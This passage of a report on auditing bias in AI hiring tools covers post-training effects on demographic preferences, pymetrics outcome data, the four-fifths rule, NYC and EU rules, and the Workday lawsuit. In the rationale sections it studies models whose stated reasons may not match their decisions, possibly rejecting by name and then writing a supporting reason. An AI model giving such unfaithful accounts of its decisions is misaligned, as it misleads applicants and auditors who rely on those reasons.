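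| Women and men | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black and white candidates | +2% | +10% | −32% |
| Disabled and non-disabled candidates | −3% | −8% | −41% |

Post-training increased all three effects. On average, the models already slightly favoured Black candidates before it began, so it did not reverse a preference for white candidates.

Part of the increase may have occurred because post-training made the models' choices less random, which would enlarge every effect by the same factor. Before post-training, qualifications also had little effect on the models' choices. Post-training made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, while the effects of gender and race became about five times as large and the effect of disability 2.5 times. Relative to qualifications, the effects of gender and race therefore grew much less than fivefold.

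*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also compared ten models before and after post-training, but signalled applicants' demographics through names and graduation dates instead of stating them. On average, post-training moved the racial gap about 1.5 points in favour of Black applicants. Almost all of this shift came from two models. The penalty for Black names fell from 7.1 points to 0.2 in Google's Gemma 3, and a 6.5-point penalty became a 1-point advantage in IBM's Granite 4.

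Gemma and Granite began with the same racial preference as employers and lost it in post-training, but most of the other models did not show this pattern. The shift towards women was also small, at 1.1 points, and halved when the researchers excluded Nvidia's Nemotron model.

Age bias changed more consistently, and in the other direction. In eight of the ten models, post-training worsened the treatment of applicants over 45 compared with those under 35, and the average change was 3.6 points. This is hard to explain as overcorrection for discrimination. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish intermediate versions, the age bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from examples of good answers. The models also improved most at matching applicants' qualifications to the job during this stage.

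The treatment of disability suggests one way to reconcile these results. Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 safety examples from Olmo's post-training data. Conversations arguing for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. Models might learn to favour the groups that such examples defend and remain prejudiced against the others. But nobody retrained the model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty disappeared.

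A better test would give several copies of one pretrained model the same post-training, except that only some copies would get the examples about fairness. If those examples cause the preference for Black names, copies trained without them should not develop it. Researchers would need to run the test with names as well as stated demographics, because results from the two currently conflict on race.

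### Stereotypes about invented groups

Models can also form a bias during a task. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, adapted a hiring game that psychologists had used with people. The player recommends applicants for 40 vacancies in a fictional city. Each vacancy has one applicant from each of four invented groups, called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player learns after each choice whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point for each success.

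Every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job, but the player doesn't know this. After a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, the player may be tempted to keep choosing Tufas for similar work and never find out that applicants from other groups would do equally well.

The jobs fall into four types, such as those like doctor and those like janitor. Let *p* be the share of a group's hires that go into each type. The researchers' measure of how unevenly a group is spread is:

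stratification = 2 + Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A group with all its hires in one type scores 2, a group split equally between two types scores 1, and a group spread evenly over all four scores 0. Random choices averaged 0.25 rather than 0, because small numbers rarely divide evenly. Human players averaged 0.84 and the leading models 1.39. OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83, close to complete segregation. Newer and larger models generally segregated the groups more than older and smaller ones did.

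Most of these stereotypes probably did not come from the models' training, because which group got which jobs varied between runs about as much as it did between human players. Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent when it answered without reasoning, so the names or order of the groups may have influenced its choices in that case.

The models lost nothing by segregating the groups, since every applicant was equally likely to succeed. When the researchers lowered the success rate to 10%, most models tried more combinations. Asking the models to be fair reduced segregation only somewhat. A bonus for variety reduced it much more, and almost all the models then segregated less than random choice would.

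The game also left out almost everything in a real application. In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced stratification by an average of 0.70, and adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. Stratification would probably be weaker in ordinary hiring, where a model can attribute success to experience or skills.

Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports that the researchers have since tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It describes a model that, after learning of one unsuccessful doctor, stopped recommending members of that doctor's group as doctors and gave them jobs as janitors.

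Economists would call this statistical discrimination based on an inaccurate belief. The belief comes from a few random results, and no employer ever held it. An ordinary paired test would not detect it, because in such a test the model judges each application without a record of earlier hires. If a hiring system keeps such a record, an auditor would have to test it over a series of decisions.

### Models as stand-ins for employers

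If a researcher had used OpenAI's models to estimate how American employers treat Black applicants, the results would have suggested that employers favoured white applicants in 2023 (GPT-3.5-turbo), favoured Black applicants in 2024 (GPT-4o-mini) and had no preference by 2026 (GPT-5.4-mini). Employers' behaviour is very unlikely to have changed that quickly, since field experiments found it stable for decades.

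A model's gap also doesn't show how much bias it inherited from employers. GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6 points. Later training must have moved it 2.7 points towards Black names if it had first learned the whole 2.1-point preference for white names that Kline and colleagues measured, but only 0.6 points if it had learned none of that preference. Both histories end in the same decisions, so an audit of the finished model can't distinguish them.

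Estimates of employers' bias also vary. The review that Wang and colleagues used found 32% fewer positive replies to Black applicants, while the American companies that Kline and colleagues studied contacted them about 8% less often. The same model could therefore look like a close or a poor match for employers, depending on which benchmark a researcher chooses.

Even a model that matched the average would give a poor picture of individual employers. Kline and colleagues found that companies differ widely in how much they discriminate. A single model has no such variety, and post-training makes different models more alike. Bone and colleagues measured the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would reject more often than not in favour of a competitor. That share rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after, when it was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger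 ones. If many employers used these models, older applicants might be rejected repeatedly for a reason those employers had never had themselves.

Researchers may still be able to use models to decide what to look for in employers. When Wang and colleagues left out a candidate's work experience, the models penalised women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than others for the omission. This resembles statistical discrimination. A researcher could test whether employers do the same by sending them matched applications with and without a work history. The replies would be evidence about employers whether or not they were consistent with the models' behaviour.

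## Records from deployed hiring tools and the rules for auditing them

Experiments on models use invented or altered applications, so they cannot show what happened to real applicants. Finding that out requires an employer's or vendor's records, which vendors rarely share.

### Four million applications to play games

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained such records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for other firms. They analysed 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people sent to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

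The tool scored applicants on 12 or 16 online games that were supposed to measure traits such as trust, planning ability and willingness to take risks. It did not read résumés or write rationales. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people already in the job from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", and 41.8% of applications received one. The researchers treat this as a rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications and a hiring manager was unlikely to look at those with that result.

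A text-based audit would have had no text to examine. A paired test that swapped Greg Baker's name for Jamal Jones's would have found no difference, because the models scored only how people played. To find out whether the tool disadvantaged any group, an auditor had to count its decisions for each group.

### The four-fifths rule

US regulators compare groups by their *selection rates*, the share of each group's applicants who are selected. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of *adverse impact* if the difference is also too large to be chance.

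Suppose a tool recommends 120 of 200 white applicants (60%) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45%). The impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which is below the threshold. To check for chance, the researchers divide the difference by its standard error, using the overall selection rate of 165 / 300 = 0.55:

*z* = (0.60 − 0.45) / √[0.55 × 0.45 × (1/200 + 1/100)] ≈ 2.5

A *z* of at least 1.96 counts as significant, so this tool fails. With the same rates but only 40 white and 20 Black applicants, *z* would be 1.1 and the tool would pass. The rule therefore tends to miss gaps at small employers, however unfair the gaps are.

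Across all pymetrics positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar analysis of pooled data and also found nothing that would prompt an investigation.

Pooling can hide large gaps, as an invented example with two jobs shows.

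| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 600 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Job B | 560 of 1,000 | 620 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Both jobs | 1,160 of 2,000 | 1,040 of 2,000 | 0.90 |

The tool clearly fails at job A, but the higher rate for Black applicants at job B brings the total close to the real pymetrics figures, which doesn't help a Black applicant who wants job A. Pooling can also create a gap in the total when no single job has one, if one group applies more often to jobs where nearly everyone is rejected.

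Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, as is done for a single employer under US guidelines. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and used a stricter threshold because they were testing hundreds of positions.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
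| Group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Group's applicants who tried at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Further applications recommended if rates had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

About 40,000 applications from Black candidates went to positions with adverse impact. If Black candidates had succeeded at the rate of the most successful group, 11,513 more of those applications would have succeeded. That is 29% of their applications to those positions and about 7% of all their applications, so the results don't mean that a quarter of applications from Black candidates failed because of race. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because a position where the gap looked large by chance was more likely to fail the test for adverse impact.

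Even grouping the positions by occupation hid nearly all of the gaps. The combined ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

The company had tried to prevent this. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) describes how pymetrics checked each measurement from its games for differences by age, gender and race, using people from several of its customers. The company also tried to remove bias from each model before use, and outside researchers it funded confirmed this for the seven models they inspected. But a model can pass a vendor's tests and still fail in use, because the people who apply for a particular job may differ from those it was tested on.

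### What the outcome records leave out

About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers had no names to guess it from. They expect that they undercounted the people affected, partly because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. The applicants who stated their race may also differ from those who did not.

The records don't show why the gaps arose. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' job performance, or of how well the games predicted it. Under US law, a gap is enough to start an investigation, but it does not by itself make the employer's conduct illegal.

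They don't show the employers' motives either. Each model learned from people the employer had already hired, so it could have picked up a past preference for one group, as in the hypothetical case of the man who hired only women he did not find threatening. It could equally have produced the same gap by picking up a habit of play that happened to be more common among one group of staff.

An audit of one employer would also miss what happened to people who applied to several. Among applicants to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If each decision had been independent, with a 41.8% chance of rejection, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. The company reused a person's game results for 330 days, so a poor result could count against an applicant at more than one employer. When the researchers analyzed the callbacks from Kline and colleagues' experiment in the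 same way, they found no more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

### What the rules ask auditors to examine

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated tools for hiring decisions to commission an independent bias audit every year. Barach (2026) explains in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* that the audit must report selection rates and impact ratios. It covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the auditor to read any reasons given for the decisions.

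A vendor may give the auditor data from many employers, and the city's worked example appears to combine such data. An audit could therefore follow the official guidance and still miss gaps like those at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately. Employers also have considerable freedom to decide that the law does not apply to them. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports a penalty of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but enforcement has been weak. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying. When state auditors checked the same companies in 2025, they found at least 17 possible violations.

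The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on explanations. It classes recruitment systems as high-risk, and so requires human oversight and checks for bias in the training data. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation when an employer relies on such a system for a decision that significantly affects them. The employer must tell them what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The rules on high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for recruitment. Employers should check which date is in force.

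An employer might try to meet this duty by passing on the model's own rationale, which may omit a main element of the decision, such as Jones's name. The right is more useful if the employer has to say how it knows that the stated factors determined the decision.

US law offers two main ways to challenge discrimination in hiring. A claim of *disparate treatment* alleges intentional discrimination, so it depends on the employer's motive. For a claim of *disparate impact*, the applicant has to show that a particular practice put a protected group at a significant disadvantage, whatever the motive. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a 2025 executive order called disparate-impact liability into question, with uncertain consequences.

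The defence turns on how a gap arises, which selection rates do not show. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, propose dividing the effect of race or gender on a score into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Suppose women score 6 points lower than men on average. Differences in education and experience might account for 4 points, names and addresses for 1.5, and gender itself for the remaining 0.5. The employer could try to justify the 4 points but would struggle to justify the rest. Yu and colleagues built 60,800 résumés from US population statistics to make such estimates, and found patterns of discrimination that were hidden in the overall gaps. The division still depends on what the auditor counts as a qualification. If discrimination kept some women from gaining experience, its effect would appear in the part of the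 gap that looks legitimate.

Barach tries to find the individual decisions behind a gap. His program scores an applicant, replaces the details associated with a protected group with ones associated with the favoured group, and scores the applicant again. If Jones scores 68 with his own details and 73 with the replacements, his own details lowered his score by 5 points. If the cut-off for an interview is 70, they also kept him from getting one, so the program flags his case.

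In a test on census data, checking the 5% of decisions that the program ranked highest uncovered 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% for a check based on group membership. But Barach defined harm by the same kind of re-scoring that the program uses, so the test shows that the program sorts cases efficiently, not that it finds everything a court would call discrimination. The program also misses any proxy that nobody has listed. Still, its explanations are based on a comparison of scores, which a model's rationale may not be.

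### How courts infer a pretext

Judges have long had to decide whether an acceptable reason is the real one. The standard method comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court case. An aircraft manufacturer had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, and later rejected him when he applied for an advertised job.

The Court set out three steps. Green first had to show that he belonged to a protected group and was qualified, and that the company rejected him and kept looking for applicants. The company then had to give a legitimate reason for rejecting him, and it cited his part in illegal protests against it. Finally, Green was entitled to a chance to show that this reason was a pretext.

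He could do so with *comparators*, people in a similar position whom the employer treated differently. The Court thought evidence that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparable would be especially relevant. It also allowed statistics on how the company treated Black workers, which might show that his rejection fitted a general pattern.

In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), a federal appeals court held that an employer's giving different justifications at different times for not hiring someone was itself evidence of pretext. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled that a jury that finds the employer's reason false may infer discrimination from that, but does not have to.

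In each case, the judge tests the reason against other evidence, such as another worker's file or an earlier statement. A reason can sound sensible and still fail, as in the jury-selection experiment.

### Reading a model's rationale as a court would

Comparators work better for models than for people. A court has to decide whether two workers were really alike, but a paired test uses two files that are identical except for the name. If the model keeps accepting Jones's file under Baker's name, "limited leadership experience" cannot be the whole reason for rejecting Jones.

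Shifting explanations are weaker evidence against a model than against a human recruiter. A recruiter who remembers why she rejected someone should give roughly the same reason in March and in June. A model writes a new explanation each time, so it may cite leadership once and communication the next time by chance.

The auditor therefore needs to know how much the reasons vary when the file stays the same. Suppose the model explains each file 20 times and gives a main reason other than its most common one 6 times for Baker and 7 times for Jones. That difference is almost no evidence about race, but the variation within each file shows that a single rationale is an unreliable account of the decision, since the model could easily have given another. If the counts were 1 and 12, the auditor would have good reason to look further.

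False reasons need similar care. A model that writes "no management experience" about someone who ran a shop for six years might simply have misread the file. But suppose it makes that mistake in 20 of 1,000 files with Baker's name and in 50 of the same files with Jones's. Random misreading alone would not explain the difference. The name might be making the model overlook the experience, or making it favour rejection and then write a reason to support it.

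In *Reeves*, the Supreme Court reasoned that an employer is in the best position to give the real reason for its decision, so a false reason suggests that it is hiding something. A model may not be in that position. An auditor can therefore use the court's methods to show that a model's rationale does not explain its decision, but not to show that the model is concealing something. A disparate impact claim does not require proof of concealment.

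### The Workday case

A closely watched American lawsuit over AI hiring has taken this second route. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools, and all of them had rejected him, sometimes within hours. The plaintiffs also argue that his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, could have revealed his race. The judge rejected the claims that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims continue, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), an article from Dayton's BIN 1340 that relays Reuters reporting.

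In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed people over 40 to join the age claim against Workday. According to its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the critical issue was whether the recommendation system had a disparate impact on older applicants, and the same evidence could settle that for all of them, however much weight each employer gave to the recommendations. The order was preliminary and did not find that Workday had discriminated.

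One tool in dispute compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs allege that a second tool uses pymetrics assessments and learns from a company's existing staff. Workday told the court that this second tool only connects employers to other companies' AI.

Workday has tried several times to narrow the case. It argued that federal age law gives job applicants no right to bring disparate-impact claims, HR Dive reports. The judge disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had also let claims under California law go ahead, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that she dismissed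 one plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, which the plaintiff did not have the court's permission to bring.

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups of applicants, with claims based on race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

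Workday's filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), show how hard an outcome audit can be without the right records. The company argues that for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged did not include it. It also says that 112 employers had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both groups.

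These are one side's arguments, and the last is weak evidence that the tools are harmless. Rejected applicants' recollections don't give selection rates, and a tool could lower older people's chances at some employers while other employers rejected them for different reasons. A proper comparison would need each applicant's age, the tool's score for them and the final decision.

Workday also told ITPro in *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its technology uses only job qualifications, not traits such as race or age. Even if that is true, the technology could still affect groups differently. The pymetrics models were not given applicants' race, yet some of them produced large racial gaps.

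### Whether a human reviewer would notice

Workday and many other vendors point out that employers keep control of the final decision, and the EU's rules also rely on human oversight. This safeguard works only if the reviewer is willing to overrule the tool and has enough information to know when to.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025) tested the first condition by asking 528 people to choose applicants for 16 occupations. The applicants' names and group memberships suggested their race. In some rounds, participants also saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written these themselves to control how strongly they favoured one race.

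Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they saw no recommendations or even-handed ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. Taking a test of implicit associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose an applicant who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

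The participants were not necessarily professional recruiters, who have more experience and more at stake. Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite one study in which people who worked with algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people who decided alone. They also cite other studies in which following the recommendations led to better or less conventional hires.

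Reviewers also need time to read rejected applications. With 2,404 applications for a position and 41.8% of them turned down, a manager who spent three minutes on each rejected file would need about 50 hours. In practice, most of those files go unread. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that when there are fewer applications, recruiters still shortlist 18% to 31% of the applicants whom a system ranks in the bottom half.

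If the reviewer saw only one file at a time, she could not tell that the tool had accepted Baker with the same record as Jones, even if she had more time. A plausible rationale may even make her less likely to look. She could more easily notice the unequal treatment if the employer also showed her similar applicants whom the tool had accepted, along with the selection rates for that job.

### What each audit can find

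The audits below differ in the records they need, which often decides whether anyone can carry them out.

| Audit | Data it needs | Bias it can find | Bias it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading single rationales | Rationales and the files they describe | Open use of a protected attribute, or reasons that the file contradicts | Any attribute that changes decisions without appearing in the reasons |
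| Comparing many rationales | Rationales for matched files, and repeats with nothing changed | Reasons or wording that a model uses more often for one group | Unequal decisions with similar wording |
| Pooled selection rates | Decisions and each applicant's group | Large gaps that run the same way in most jobs | Gaps in particular jobs that cancel out |
| Selection rates by position | The same, with the position and enough applicants from each group | Gaps in particular jobs, even if the tool never sees names | The cause of a gap, and gaps in jobs with few applicants |
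| Paired test | Access to the tool, or an employer willing to consider the applications, and files that differ in one detail | The effect of that detail on decisions | Untested details, and gaps that come from qualifications or test results |
| Separating qualifications from proxies | Scores, group, qualifications, and details such as name and address | Whether a gap arises through job-related factors | Earlier discrimination that affected the qualifications |
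| Following applicants across employers | Linked records from many employers | Repeated rejection by one vendor's models | Whether those rejections were justified |
| Legal inquiry into pretext | The employer's reasons over time, comparable cases and statistics | Reasons that the employer did not apply to everyone | Cases that nobody brings, and unfair rules that the employer applies consistently |
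| Human review of single cases | The file and the tool's recommendation | Obvious mistakes | Bias that shows only in comparisons, or that the reviewer adopts from the tool |
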